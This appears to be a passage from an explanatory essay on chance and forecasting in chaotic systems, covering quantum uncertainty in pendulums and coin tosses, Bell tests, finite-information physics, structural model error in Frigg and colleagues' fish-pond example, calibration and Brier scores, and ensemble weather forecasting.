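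Real objects fall much sooner. In *The Not-so-simple Pendulum*, Lynch (2014) uses purely classical equations to calculate that a 10 cm pendulum starting 10⁻¹⁰ radian from upright swings to the bottom in 2.5 seconds. He therefore denies that tipping is a quantum effect, and cites the physicist Don Easton, who called the idea "an urban myth of physics". In *Solution to Problem "Delicate Balance" 09/03*, Florakis estimates that thermal motion makes a pencil visibly tilt in under 2 seconds, compared with more than 3 for quantum uncertainty alone. Air would also disturb our double pendulum. By Florakis's method, heat at room temperature would topple it in about 4.5 seconds, and an aiming error of 0.0001 radian topples it in 1.7.

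Lynch is right about real pencils. But a pencil that falls because it wasn't balanced carefully enough falls towards the side it was already leaning to, so a better measurement could have predicted the direction. According to standard quantum mechanics, no measurement could predict which way a pendulum will fall if it is balanced as well as the uncertainty principle allows.

Quantum uncertainty also keeps growing after a badly aimed pendulum has fallen. If errors grow exponentially at an average rate of 3 per second while it tumbles, a spread of 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ radian reaches one radian in about 14 seconds.

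Quantum mechanics allows this growth, even though two nearly identical quantum states stay nearly identical. Sun and Zeng (2023), in *Quantum Chaology of Double Rod Pendulum*, point out that the Schrödinger equation, which governs quantum states, is linear and so has no sensitive dependence on the starting state. Gisin (2026), in *From Quantum Cryptography to Intuitionism and beyond*, credits the physicist Leslie Ballentine with noticing that the overlap of two classical probability densities also stays constant. Yet a single classical density can still spread from a tiny patch across all the available angles, and so can a single quantum state.

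### Whether every coin toss is a quantum event

In *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse*, Albrecht and Phillips (2012) argue that every successful use of probability to describe physical randomness has a quantum origin. Their claim does not cover a scientist's degree of belief in a theory, which they regard as a personal choice.

Their main evidence is an estimate of how many collisions it takes for quantum uncertainty to matter. The more precise a ball's sideways position is, the less precise its sideways momentum, and the further it may drift before its next collision. For a billiard ball that travels a metre between collisions at a metre per second, the best compromise leaves its path uncertain by about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ metres. Each collision then multiplies the uncertainty by

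1 + 2l/r,

where l is the distance between collisions and r the ball's radius. For billiards this factor is about 70. Albrecht and Phillips count the collisions until the uncertainty is as large as the radius, when it is no longer settled which ball comes next.

| System | Uncertainty at the start, in metres | Collisions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Bumper cars | 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 25 |
| Billiard balls | 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 8 |
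| Water molecules | 1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.6 |
| Air molecules | 3 × 10⁻⁹ | −0.3 |

The negative figure for air means the uncertainty is larger than a molecule before any collision magnifies it. On this estimate, all random motion in air and water is quantum in origin.

Albrecht and Phillips then try to connect this to coins. The timing of human nerve signals varies by about a millisecond, partly because water molecules jostle the proteins that open and close channels in nerve cells. If that jostling is quantum in origin, so is the variation in timing. They calculate that this variation changes a coin's rotation by about half a turn, which is enough to make the result a quantum event.

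However, their coin is one centimetre wide, turns more than 600 times a second and leaves the hand at 10 metres per second, which would carry it about five metres up. The coins Diaconis watched turned only about 38 times a second. At that rate, the same variation in timing changes the result by less than 3% of a turn. Other unsteadiness in the hand may make up the difference, but the calculation, which Albrecht and Phillips describe as only "a plausibility argument", doesn't show that.

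Albrecht and Phillips report a different objection, raised by the physicist Sean Carroll. People can bet sensibly on the millionth digit of pi, even though there is nothing quantum about pi. They reply that such bets are fair only if nobody picked the digits for their values. That choice depends on someone's nervous system or on a device such as a roulette wheel, so they trace the randomness to the choice. This explains why a long series of bets comes out even, but not why a person asked about one particular digit should be 10% confident that it is a 7.

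Their estimates also show only that quantum uncertainty could produce the randomness we see; they don't rule out other sources. Even in a purely classical world, a fast-spinning wheel would land on red half the time if its starting speeds were spread smoothly, whatever caused the spread.

Quantum mechanics could still help answer the objection that deriving such probabilities from mechanics is circular. If a quantum state supplies the starting density, that density is smooth and doesn't depend on what anyone knows. But the quantum spread of a heavy wheel's speed is far narrower than the ranges of speed that lead to red or black, so something must first magnify it. The spinner's nerves and muscles might do this, but nobody has traced the whole process.

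### Bell's theorem

Quantum uncertainty makes a pendulum intrinsically random only if that uncertainty is more than our ignorance. On the standard view, which Bera, Acín and colleagues (2016) adopt in *Randomness in Quantum Mechanics*, someone can know a particle's quantum state exactly and still be unable to predict the result of a measurement. Albert Einstein and others suspected that the quantum state was an incomplete description and that further facts, called hidden variables, determined the result.

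In 1964 the physicist John Bell showed that experiments could rule out a large class of such explanations. In a later version of his argument, a source sends pairs of particles to two distant stations. Each station measures its particle with one of two settings and gets +1 or −1. Suppose that each pair carries fixed answers, A and A′ for the two settings at one station and B and B′ for those at the other. Now consider

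A(B + B′) + A′(B − B′).

Since B and B′ are each +1 or −1, one bracket is zero and the other is +2 or −2, so the whole expression is +2 or −2. Its average over many pairs, S, must therefore lie between −2 and 2. Experimenters can measure only one of the four products for each pair, but they can estimate each product's average from the pairs measured with the corresponding settings. Quantum mechanics predicts that S can reach 2√2, or about 2.83.

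The bound depends on three assumptions:

- Locality: the result at one station doesn't depend on the setting at the other. This is why the same B can appear alongside both A and A′.
- Independent settings: the hidden variables have no connection with the settings that the experimenters choose. Otherwise, the pairs measured with one combination of settings might not be typical.
- Single outcomes: each measurement has exactly one result.

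The bound still holds if the hidden variables fix only the probabilities of the results, as long as those probabilities are local. Bera and colleagues credit three groups with closing the main experimental loopholes in 2015. The Delft group used electrons in diamonds 1.3 kilometres apart and found S to be about 2.4.

If S is above 2 and all three assumptions hold, something about the results was not settled in advance. Engineers can use this to certify random numbers without trusting the device that produces them. If the devices obey quantum mechanics and don't communicate, the probability of guessing a result correctly in advance is at most

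½ + ½√(2 − S²/4).

This is 100% when S is 2, about 87% when it is 2.42 and 50% when it is 2√2. In 2010, Stefano Pironio and colleagues certified 42 new random bits in this way, using two trapped atoms about a metre apart. By 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and the University of Colorado Boulder were running a public service based on the same principle. In its first 40 days, it produced a certified string of 512 bits in 7,434 of 7,454 attempts. Another team certified more than 71,000 bits in 2025 with a quantum computer, but that method assumes that ordinary computers are slow to imitate one.

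None of this proves that the world is indeterministic. In *Physics without Determinism*, Del Santo and Gisin (2019) explain that a Bell test can turn a tiny amount of initial randomness into almost any amount, but physics cannot demonstrate that the initial randomness exists. A deterministic world could produce the same results if the past fixed both the settings and the particles' hidden variables in the right way.

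### Deterministic versions of quantum mechanics

David Bohm found a less contrived way to keep determinism. In his theory, published in 1952 and now called Bohmian mechanics, particles always have exact positions, and the quantum state determines their velocities. Bell's theorem doesn't rule out this theory because the theory is nonlocal, meaning that one particle's velocity can depend instantly on the position of another far away. If the particles' starting positions follow the distribution that standard quantum mechanics gives, their later positions do too, and the two theories make the same predictions.

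In Bohmian mechanics, the exact positions of a balanced pendulum's particles within their tiny spread determine which way it falls. But nobody can learn those positions more precisely than the uncertainty principle allows, so this determinism doesn't help anyone predict the fall. Bohm called his probabilities "only a practical necessity", like those of classical statistical mechanics. In his theory, as with a classical pendulum, we still have to explain why the starting states should follow one distribution and not another.

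Bohmian mechanics requires instant influences between distant particles, which many physicists dislike because they fit badly with relativity. This is a reason to doubt the theory, but no experiment can decide between it and standard quantum mechanics if their predictions are the same. Bera and colleagues acknowledge this and say they adopt the standard view as a free choice.

Many-worlds theories are also deterministic. They include only the quantum state and the Schrödinger equation, and measurements in them don't have single outcomes. When quantum uncertainty has grown large enough for a pendulum to fall either way, it falls to the left in one branch of the world and to the right in another. The earlier quantum state determines both branches, so there is no intrinsic randomness.

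Many-worlds theories make it hard to say what the probabilities measure. Suppose standard quantum mechanics gives an 84% probability that the pendulum falls to the right. In many-worlds theories it certainly falls both ways, so the 84% can't be the probability that one fall happens instead of the other. The physicist David Deutsch and the philosopher David Wallace argue that a rational person would still bet according to these probabilities. *Against Many Worlds* (2026) replies that nobody can derive the probabilities from the physical structure alone, and that any principle added to derive them amounts to assuming them. Much the same objection applies to deriving probabilities from a pendulum's equations.

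Spontaneous-collapse theories add random jumps to the Schrödinger equation. If one of them were true, magnified quantum uncertainty would make pendulums intrinsically random. The jumps slightly change the predictions of standard quantum mechanics, so experiments can test these theories.

### Numbers with infinitely many digits

The second argument does not depend on quantum mechanics. Classical mechanics can determine a chaotic system's future for all time only if the starting conditions are exact to infinitely many digits. In a 1955 passage quoted by Del Santo and Gisin, the physicist Max Born objected that statements giving a quantity a completely definite value "seem to me to have no physical meaning". A length of exactly π centimetres would mean something only if we could distinguish it from every length that agrees with π to some finite number of decimal places, which no instrument can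 do. *Was Schrödinger ever a determinist?* (2026) suggests that Erwin Schrödinger may also have foreseen how close classical and quantum physics would come once physicists questioned classical determinism.

In *Indeterminism in Physics, Classical Chaos and Bohmian Mechanics*, Gisin (2018) argues that the position of a marble's centre cannot be a real number. Almost every real number has infinitely many digits with no pattern, and therefore contains infinite information. A marble in a cubic centimetre of space cannot contain infinite information, he argues, because storing each bit takes up some room. In the doubling map, the billionth binary digit of the starting number determines which half of the interval the system is in nearly a billion steps later. If that digit doesn't exist at the start, nothing yet determines which half that will be.

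*Superluminal Transformations and Indeterminism* (2026), which Del Santo co-wrote, distinguishes two assumptions behind classical determinism: that the equations have unique solutions and that the starting conditions are infinitely precise. Norton's dome violates the first, while Gisin and Del Santo reject the second without changing the equations.

Their replacement for a real number is a "finite-information quantity". Each binary digit has a propensity, q, which is an objective tendency to turn out to be 1. A digit with a propensity of 0 or 1 is already definite, and one with a propensity of ½ is completely open. The information in a digit is

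1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂(1 − q),

which is one bit for a definite digit and zero for an open one. The total over all the digits must be finite.

Suppose the first 20 binary digits of a starting number are definite, the next has a propensity of 0.3 to be 1, and each of the rest has a propensity of ½. The number then contains about 20.1 bits of information. In the doubling map, the first 20 results are settled, the next has a 30% probability of being 1, and the rest are like tosses of a fair coin. A forecaster who assumes the number is exact could use the same probabilities to describe incomplete knowledge of it. On the finite-information view, the propensities are the complete state, so there is nothing more to know.

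Del Santo and Gisin considered simpler replacements for the real numbers. One is to cut every number off at a fixed decimal place, but then the precision depends on the choice of units. Another is to allow only fractions, but then no number can give the length of the diagonal of a square with one-metre sides, because √2 is not a fraction. Every digit of a fraction is also still fixed in advance.

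### Objections to finite information

Changing units also causes a problem for finite-information quantities, as the metrologists Callegaro, Pennecchi and Bich pointed out, because it can make independent digits dependent. Suppose a length is between 0 and 1 yard, and its binary digits are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. In feet, the length is between 0 and 3, so its whole-number part is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2, which are 00, 01 and 10 in binary. Each of these two digits has a one-third chance of being 1. If they were independent, both would be 1 a ninth of the time, but they are never both 1.

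Del Santo and Gisin (2020) accepted the point in *Reply to a "Comment on 'Physics without determinism'"* but said it affects only their simplest example. They suggested setting each digit to the majority value of the last few random bits, which makes neighbouring digits depend on each other from the start. They left open how many bits to use.

A deeper objection relies on a distinction that *Should Classical Physics Be Interpreted Indeterministically?* (2020) draws between a thing and its representation, here a length and the number that describes it. A rod's length can be exactly 1 in one system of units and need endless digits in another, but changing the units adds no information to the rod. Gisin's argument about storage shows that nobody could write all the digits down in a small space or read them from it. To conclude that the digits don't exist, he must also assume that a physical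 quantity cannot be more precise than any possible record of it. Born would have accepted that assumption, but a defender of classical determinism doesn't have to.

The proposal also needs an account of when open digits become definite, which Del Santo and Gisin call the classical measurement problem, after the similar problem in quantum mechanics. If we measure a length twice, the digits we found the first time stay the same, and a better instrument adds new ones. The digits might become definite by themselves at some natural rate, but no single rate suits every system, because one chaotic map may use up one digit per step and another a thousand. Measurements might instead make them definite, but then the theory would need a definition of measurement.

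More recent work has changed the mathematics without solving this problem. *Naturalistic intuitionism for physics* (2025), which Gisin wrote with Bruno Bentzen and Del Santo, uses intuitionistic mathematics, in which numbers can develop over time and a statement about a digit that is not yet determined is neither true nor false. In his 2026 paper, Gisin imagines a small patch of possible states in a chaotic weather model. Once the patch has stretched to include both hot and cold days, a random "classical collapse" leaves only one of them. He speculates that there may be a maximum rate at which new information can appear in a given volume, but calls this sketch too vague to count as a model.

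Finite-information mechanics makes the same predictions as the ordinary version, so no experiment could show that it is the better theory. Gisin's best argument is that most physicists are inconsistent, because they reject Bohm's exact positions as unobservable additions to quantum mechanics but accept the unobservable digits of classical mechanics. Someone could reply that the digits make classical mechanics simpler, and Gisin grants that the deterministic version has some elegance, but Bohm's supporters say the same about his theory.

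In *Indeterminism and classical mechanics*, Givental (2026) relies less on information and more on chaos. He simulated a point bouncing around a square table, 4 metres wide, with a round obstacle in the middle, then repeated the run with the obstacle's radius larger by 10⁻³⁵ metres. This is roughly the Planck length, below which many physicists think distance has no meaning. The two paths visibly separated after about 100 bounces, 29 of them off the obstacle, which took 9 seconds at 20 metres per second. Givental concludes that the equations don't define a single physical path for longer than that.

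His conclusion hardly depends on the exact size of the smallest meaningful length. If it were 10⁻⁷⁰ metres, the paths would take only about twice as long to separate. The conclusion does not apply to regular systems such as a gently swinging pendulum, where a small error grows so slowly that it would stay negligible for longer than the age of the universe. Each of his simulated paths follows deterministically from exact numbers, so the simulation demonstrates sensitivity, not indeterminism. The indeterminism comes from his premise that the difference between the two radii has no physical meaning. For real objects he traces this ultimately to quantum mechanics, where Bohm's theory is again a deterministic alternative.

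### What would change for a forecaster

If either argument is right, better measurements can extend a forecast only up to a limit. The table shows how long different starting errors take to grow to 1 radian in a tumbling pendulum with 1 m rods, again at an average growth rate of 3 per second.

| Source of error | Size, in radians | Time to reach 1 radian |
|---|---|---|
| A good instrument | 10⁻⁴ | 3 seconds |
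| Heat at room temperature | 5 × 10⁻¹² | 9 seconds |
| Quantum uncertainty | 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 14 seconds |
| The Planck length | 2 × 10⁻³⁵ | 27 seconds |

Even an ideal forecaster could therefore predict no more than about 14 seconds ahead. Bohmian mechanics imposes the same limit, because the exact particle positions it assumes are inaccessible. The finite-information proposal gives no definite figure because it doesn't specify how many digits exist, although Gisin suggests taking the limit from quantum mechanics.

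The forecaster's calculations would stay the same, because instrument error is so much larger than quantum uncertainty that including both in the starting density makes no noticeable difference. The meaning of the result could change, depending on how far ahead the forecast looks. After five seconds, quantum uncertainty is still less than 10⁻¹¹ radian. A 62% probability that the outer rod will then be on the left reflects almost entirely the forecaster's ignorance, because the real chance is extremely close to zero or one unless the rod is about to cross the vertical. For a forecast one minute ahead, the probability of about 50% would be a real chance under standard quantum mechanics.

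Unlike in a chaotic pendulum, errors grow slowly during a coin's flight, so quantum uncertainty in the coin's angle reaches only about 10⁻¹⁴ radian in half a second. Apart from the effects of the air and the catching hand, the result is practically settled once the coin leaves the thumb. If a coin toss has a real chance of one half, that chance exists before the throw, while the thrower's nerves and muscles can still affect the speed and spin.

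## Whether probabilities from an imperfect model can be trusted

A forecaster with the right equations but a poor instrument can assign a probability density to the pendulum's starting states and use it to calculate the probabilities of later states. If the equations are wrong, those calculated probabilities may be wrong too, however carefully the forecaster chose the starting density.

### Uncertain masses

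The mildest case is a forecaster whose equations have the right form but contain numbers she knows only roughly, such as the masses of the pendulum's two bobs. These numbers are the model's parameters. For rods of equal length, only the ratio of the masses matters. If μ is the outer bob's share of the total mass, errors near the upright position grow at a rate of

α = √[(g/L) / (1 − √μ)]

in the fast mode. For equal masses and 1 m rods, this is the familiar 5.8 per second. If the inner bob is 5% lighter and the outer one 5% heavier, the rate is 6.0, and in the opposite case it is 5.6.

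This small difference soon matters. Suppose someone releases the pendulum one degree from upright in the fast mode. When the pendulum with equal masses leans 1 radian, the other two lean about 1.16 and 0.87 radians. By then the instrument's error has grown to only about 0.006 radians, so the uncertainty in the masses matters far more.

Costiche, Coimbra-Araújo and Schulz (2022), in *A connection between Lyapunov exponents and sensitive dependence on parameters*, simulated a double pendulum whose masses could each differ from 1 by up to 5%. They released it from rest with the inner rod horizontal and the outer rod 120 degrees from hanging. Within this range of masses, the Lyapunov exponent was at most 0.0155 higher than for equal masses. They treat this difference as the rate at which two pendulums with different masses separate, but that seems too slow. The difference measures how much faster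 small errors grow in one pendulum than in the other. The pendulums themselves should separate at roughly the full Lyapunov rate, because a wrong mass adds a small error at every moment and the motion magnifies each one.

Costiche and colleagues scanned the range of masses without saying how probable each value was. A forecaster can also assign the masses a probability density. She treats the mass ratio as a fifth, constant quantity in the pendulum's state and draws a different ratio for each run of her ensemble. She can then use Bayes' rule to update the probabilities of the ratio as she does those of the angles. In the one-degree release, a single good reading of the lean after 0.8 seconds would reduce the uncertainty in the masses from 5% to about 0.2%.

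### Missing friction

No choice of masses can correct an equation that leaves out friction. A single pendulum with friction obeys

d²θ/dt² = −ω₀² sin θ − b dθ/dt,

where ω₀ is its natural frequency for small swings and b is the strength of the damping. Its energy falls whenever it is moving. In the textbook equation, b is zero and the energy stays constant whatever the value of ω₀. If we fit the textbook equation to a recording, we can match the first few swings, but the model will keep swinging after the real pendulum has stopped. This is a structural model error, a difference between the form of the model's equations and the true laws that no choice of parameters removes.

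Ignoring friction can ruin a long forecast for a double pendulum, even if the forecast gives only probabilities. Suppose a pendulum released from upright loses 2% of its energy per second. After 55 seconds it has a third of its original energy, too little for the outer rod to go over the top. A forecaster using the frictionless equations would still expect a flip about every 1.5 seconds. Much later, when the outer rod is certain to be hanging motionless, she would give it a 50% probability of being far from the vertical.

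Often nobody knows which term is missing from a model, so it can't simply be added. *Robust Hybrid Learning With Expert Augmentation* (Wehenkel, Behrmann and colleagues, 2022) studies models that combine known equations with a correction learned from data. In one example, the known equation describes a frictionless pendulum, but the recordings come from a damped one. One existing method looks for the smallest correction that makes the model fit the recordings. Such combined models worked well for pendulums like those in the training data but performed far worse for pendulums with other natural frequencies, because the part that estimates frequency from a recording had not been trained on such frequencies. Wehenkel and colleagues therefore used the combined model to generate artificial recordings over a wider range of frequencies and retrained that part on them. They also tested the method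 on recordings of a real double pendulum.

### Laplace's demon and his apprentices

Omitting a friction term can introduce a large structural error into a model. Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014) argue in *Laplace's demon and the adventures of his apprentices* that even a tiny structural error can make a model's probabilities badly misleading.

Frigg and colleagues imagine that Laplace's demon has two apprentices, both of whom can calculate anything instantly. The Senior Apprentice knows the true laws but can't observe the starting state exactly. The Freshman Apprentice has the same imperfect observations, and his laws are also slightly wrong. He believes that a model close enough to the truth will give probabilities close enough to the truth. They call this belief the closeness-to-goodness link.

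The demon asks both apprentices to forecast the number of fish in a pond, expressed as a fraction x of the most it could hold. The Freshman uses the logistic map, so his forecast for the next week is

y = 4x(1 − x).

The true law multiplies this by a factor that is always close to 1:

next x = 4x(1 − x) × [(1 − ε) + (4/5)ε(1 + x − x²)], with ε = 0.1.

This is equivalent to subtracting 0.02y(1 − y) from the Freshman's forecast y. His error over one week is therefore never more than 0.005, and the two laws are hard to tell apart on a graph.

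Both apprentices start from the same ensemble of 1,024 states, scattered in a bell curve around the true one. They divide the range from 0 to 1 into 32 equal bins and count how many members fall into each. Their results overlap fairly well after two weeks and after four, but hardly overlap after eight. By then the true state is still consistent with the Senior Apprentice's density, while the Freshman assigns high probabilities to outcomes that don't happen and almost no probability to the actual outcome.

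Frigg and colleagues then repeated the test with 2,048 different starting densities, in case the first was unlucky. They measured the mismatch by the relative entropy, which is the average of

ln(true probability / model probability),

weighted by the true probabilities. It is zero if the two densities agree. After eight weeks the Freshman's density was in line with the Senior's in only about a quarter of the cases, and in almost half the relative entropy was 7 or more. At 7, the model's probability for what actually happens is typically about a thousand times too small.

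### The Pond Casino

The Freshman next opens a casino that takes bets on which bin the fish population will fall into after four weeks. He offers fair odds according to his own probabilities, so a £1 bet on a bin he gives a 10% chance pays £10 if it wins. At four weeks his density still looks much like the Senior Apprentice's, so he expects to do reasonably well.

Nine gamblers started with £1,000 each, and each bet a tenth of his money in every round. The first bet on bins with a probability above 50%, the second on bins between 25% and 50%, and so on down to the least probable bins. None of them knew more about the fish than the Freshman did. After 2,500 rounds, seven had at least ten times their starting money and the other two were broke. Frigg and colleagues repeated the game with 2,048 starting densities, giving the casino £1,000,000 each time. It usually went bust after a few rounds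 and never lasted more than 40.

The casino loses money because its gains when the Freshman's probabilities are too high don't make up for its losses when they are too low. If he gives 50% to a bin that can't come up, a punter who bets £1 on it loses £1. If he gives 1% to a bin whose correct probability is 20%, a £1 bet pays £100 a fifth of the time, so the casino pays out an average of £20 for every £1 it takes.

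Frigg and colleagues suggest that the Freshman shorten his odds. He could raise every probability below a certain threshold to that threshold. With a threshold of 0.2, a bin with a probability of 5% pays £5 instead of £20. Only two punters still won money with a threshold of 0.05, and only one did with 0.1. With 0.2, the casino could stay in business. He could also replace each probability p with 1 − β(1 − p), where β is slightly less than 1. With β at 0.8, a probability of 5% becomes 24%, and no punter made money.

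The resulting numbers add up to more than 1, so they aren't probabilities. Frigg and colleagues accept this. They think that someone who knows a model is wrong shouldn't have exact probabilities based on it, and that the shortened odds better express what such a person believes.

### How the two forecasts separated

Following a single starting state shows what went wrong. Suppose the pond begins at exactly 0.2 and the Freshman knows this.

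| Week | True value | Freshman's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.925 | 0.922 |
| 4 | 0.790 | 0.822 |
| 6 | 0.896 | 0.971 |
| 8 | 0.931 | 0.402 |

The logistic map doubles small errors each week on average. An error of 0.005 made in the first week needs six or seven doublings to reach one half, so the forecast should become useless after about eight weeks, and it does. A small structural error therefore limits a forecast much as a small measurement error does, but a better instrument doesn't reduce it. Once the measurement error is below 0.005, the Freshman gains very little by measuring more precisely.

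The Freshman may even make his probabilities worse by reducing his starting uncertainty. While errors are small, the motion stretches the ensemble and magnifies the model's mistakes at the same rate. The gap between his density and the correct one, as a multiple of the density's width, therefore soon settles at very roughly the one-week error divided by the starting uncertainty. If the starting uncertainty is 0.05, the gap is about a tenth of the width and hardly matters. If it is 0.0005, the gap is about ten widths, and the Freshman is confident in a wrong forecast.

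This suggests that the Freshman could widen his starting density instead of shortening the odds. If he starts his model at 0.19807 instead of 0.2, his forecast stays within 0.002 of the true value for all eight weeks. His model can follow the real population, but only from a slightly wrong starting state. If he widens his starting density from 0.0005 to about 0.002, it will include that state. His ensemble then starts four times as wide, so he loses about two weeks of useful forecast, but he can keep using ordinary probabilities.

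Widening the range of starting values won't always be enough. Frigg and colleagues cite an argument by Kevin Judd and Leonard Smith that when a model differs from the real system, no path of the model will in general stay consistent with the observations indefinitely. This applies even to the pond, where measurements accurate to 0.0001 would soon rule out the path that starts at 0.19807. The forecaster then also has to add uncertainty at every step, for instance by making small random changes to each member of the ensemble. Deciding how much to add is harder, because outside the thought experiment nobody has the true law to compare the model with.

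### Whether the fish pond is typical

To argue that the example doesn't depend on some peculiarity of the logistic map, Frigg and colleagues appeal to a general property called structural stability. A law is structurally stable if every sufficiently similar law has the same overall pattern of motion, meaning that a continuous relabelling of the states turns the paths of one into the paths of the other. The mathematician Stephen Smale proved in 1966 that some laws are not structurally stable and can't even be approximated by laws that are. Nobody has shown that complicated models such as climate models are structurally stable, so Frigg and colleagues think anyone who uses one to make predictions should have to argue that it is. They admit that they haven't rigorously proved that instability makes the probabilities diverge.

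In *The adventures of climate science in the sweet land of idle arguments* (2016), the philosophers Eric Winsberg and William Goodwin object that most of these claims are overstated. They distinguish two readings of the argument's scope, which have very different implications for climate science. They describe the case against climate models as an argument by analogy. In *Missing the Forest for the Fish* (2016), they add that important differences between the pond and many real modelling projects weaken the analogy.

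Forecasting a value at a particular time is different from forecasting a long-run average. In the pond, the two apprentices' densities begin to look alike again by week 16, and by week 32 both resemble the invariant density of the logistic map. Someone who wanted to know only how often the pond is nearly full could use either law. Frigg and colleagues reply that similar laws need not have similar invariant densities, and that the climate may not have an invariant density at all because conditions keep changing. Their main target is the UK's official climate projections from 2009, which offered probabilities for such things as the temperature on the hottest day in central London in 2080. They doubt those probabilities, but not that humans are causing climate change.

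*An Antidote for Hawkmoths* (Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg, 2017) gives the most technical reply. The "hawkmoth effect" is sensitivity to the form of a model's equations, named by analogy with the butterfly effect. *Climate modelling and structural stability* (Lam, 2021) explains their objection that a lack of structural stability, unlike chaos, doesn't come with a rate at which errors grow. It means only that no continuous relabelling exists between some pair of similar laws, which doesn't determine how large the difference between their forecasts will be or when it will appear.

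The fish pond example supports this objection. The logistic map is not structurally stable, because multiplying it by a number very slightly below 1 can produce a law that settles into a repeating cycle. The true law of the pond is equivalent to the Freshman's logistic map under a continuous relabelling, yet their forecasts separate within eight weeks. Conversely, two laws that differ by only a trillionth at each step could be inequivalent and still agree for about 40 weeks. So a forecaster can learn very little from a model's structural stability about whether to trust its probabilities for next month.

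Lam adds that Smale's theorem doesn't show that most laws are unstable in the ordinary sense of "most", and that whole classes of climate models could still be stable. He still thinks stability is worth studying, because a model whose general behaviour differs from the climate's could mislead people even if nobody can say how fast errors grow. In *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, Frigg and Smith (2022) maintain that the criticisms fail. Their own claim is conditional: if a model is structurally unstable, structural errors limit its ability to give useful probabilities.

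Lam observes that both sides agree structural error can be a real problem in some cases. That part of the argument holds, because a density that allows only for measurement error will be too narrow if the model's own errors are larger. The example doesn't show that this happens in most models, or that forecasters can do nothing about it. Frigg and colleagues are right that nobody can list every possible model and give each a probability. But someone who has made thousands of forecasts with the same model doesn't need such a list, because they can see from the record how wrong the model usually is.

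### Comparing probabilities with outcomes

A single outcome can rarely show that a probability was wrong. If a forecaster gives rain a 70% probability and the day stays dry, her forecast may still have been right, because about 30% of such days should be dry. We can test her only on many forecasts together. She is calibrated if events to which she gives a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability she uses.

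A reliability diagram shows whether a forecaster is calibrated. We group her forecasts by probability and plot how often the event happened in each group against that probability. If she is calibrated, the points lie close to the diagonal. If events she calls 90% likely happen only 75% of the time and events she calls 10% likely happen 25% of the time, the line through the points is flatter than the diagonal and she is overconfident. Each point also has some sampling error. If a calibrated forecaster makes 30 forecasts of 80%, we should expect 24 events, give or take about two.

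An ensemble offers another test. If the forecast is good, reality should behave like one more member of the ensemble. With 50 members, the real temperature should therefore be above or below all of them in about 2 cases out of 51, or 4%. The ensemble's spread should also match its error. If there are M members, then over many forecasts

average squared error of the ensemble's mean = (1 + 1/M) × average variance of the members.

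Suppose an ensemble's temperatures have a typical spread of 1.5 degrees, but its mean is typically wrong by 2.1 degrees. Either the starting density is too narrow or the model has errors that the ensemble doesn't account for. In either case, the forecaster should widen her distribution by a factor of about 1.4. The Freshman could have discovered his overconfidence the same way, by noticing in the first few rounds how often the outcome fell in bins he had given a 1% probability.

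### Scoring a forecast

A forecast can be calibrated without being useful. Suppose it rains on 31 of 100 days. Ann gives a 31% probability of rain every day. Ben says 80% on 30 of the days, and it rains on 24 of them. He says 10% on the other 70, and it rains on 7. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only Ben's forecasts help anyone decide when to take an umbrella. Cleo separates the days as Ben does, but says 100% when he says 80% and 0% when he says 10%, so her forecasts are not calibrated.

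The Brier score takes both qualities into account. It is the average of

(p − o)²,

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

| Forecaster | Probabilities | Calibrated? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 31% every day | Yes | 0.214 |
| Ben | 80% or 10% | Yes | 0.111 |
| Cleo | 100% or 0% | No | 0.130 |

Cleo is wrong on 13 days and scores 1 on each. She still does better than Ann, because telling wet days from dry ones matters more here than being calibrated, but she would do even better if she admitted some doubt.

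The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they really believe. If someone believes the probability is p but announces q, she should expect a score of

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The last term is zero only if q equals p. Under some other scoring rules, the forecaster might do better by exaggerating. If the penalty were the absolute difference between p and o, for example, a forecaster who believed in an 80% chance of rain would expect a penalty of 0.32 for saying 80% and only 0.20 for saying 100%.

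For a quantity such as temperature, forecasters often use the continuous ranked probability score. It adds up the Brier scores for every question of the form "Will the temperature be below this value?", so the score covers the whole distribution.

### Weather forecasting with ensembles

Weather services have tested probabilities from chaotic models more thoroughly than anyone else, because they forecast every day and soon learn what happened. Lorenz concluded from his 1963 model that if the atmosphere behaves similarly, nobody can forecast it far ahead without knowing its present state exactly.

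In *Stochastic Dynamic Prediction* (1969), the meteorologist Edward Epstein proposed that forecasters predict a probability density instead of a single future state. He derived equations for how the average and the spread of each quantity change with time. However, a model with N quantities has N(N + 1)/2 variances and covariances to track, or about half a million when N is only a thousand. In 1974 Cecil Leith proposed the more practical method of running an ordinary forecast many times from slightly different starting states.

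The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts and the US National Meteorological Center both began issuing ensemble forecasts in late 1992. The European Centre's main physical ensemble now has 51 members. One starts from the best estimate of the present weather, and the other 50 start from altered versions of that estimate.

Varying only the starting states made the ensembles too narrow, as we should expect if the models also have errors. Clouds and gusts are smaller than the squares of a model's grid, so the model can represent only their average effects. Since the late 1990s, the European Centre has therefore also varied these effects at random during each run. These variations play the same role as the random kicks the Freshman needed, and the centre can adjust their size by comparing the ensemble's spread with the errors of past forecasts.

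For the large patterns of pressure and wind several kilometres up, the average spread of an ensemble is now close to its average error over most of the forecast period. For rain and for temperatures near the ground, raw ensembles still usually have too little spread, partly because one grid square may contain both a hilltop and a valley. Weather services correct much of this by comparing past forecasts with what happened at each place.

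None of this is available for a forecast of the hottest day in London in 2080, because there is no record of similar forecasts and the climate of 2080 may differ from any in which the model could have been tested. The worry that Frigg and his co-authors raise is therefore much stronger for detailed climate projections than for tomorrow's rain. It is also stronger for rare events, because distinguishing a real frequency of 1% from one of 2% takes at least several hundred forecasts of 1%.

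### Ensembles learned from past weather

Some of the best ensembles no longer use the equations of physics to calculate how the weather changes. GenCast, a machine-learning model from Google DeepMind, learned from 40 years of reconstructed weather. It takes the two latest states of the atmosphere and a set of random numbers, and produces one plausible state for 12 hours later. Repeating this gives a 15-day forecast, and different random numbers give different members of the ensemble. In *Probabilistic Weather Forecasting with Machine Learning* (2024), Ilan Price and colleagues found that GenCast scored better than the European Centre's physical ensemble on 97.2% of 1,320 combinations of quantity, height and forecast length.

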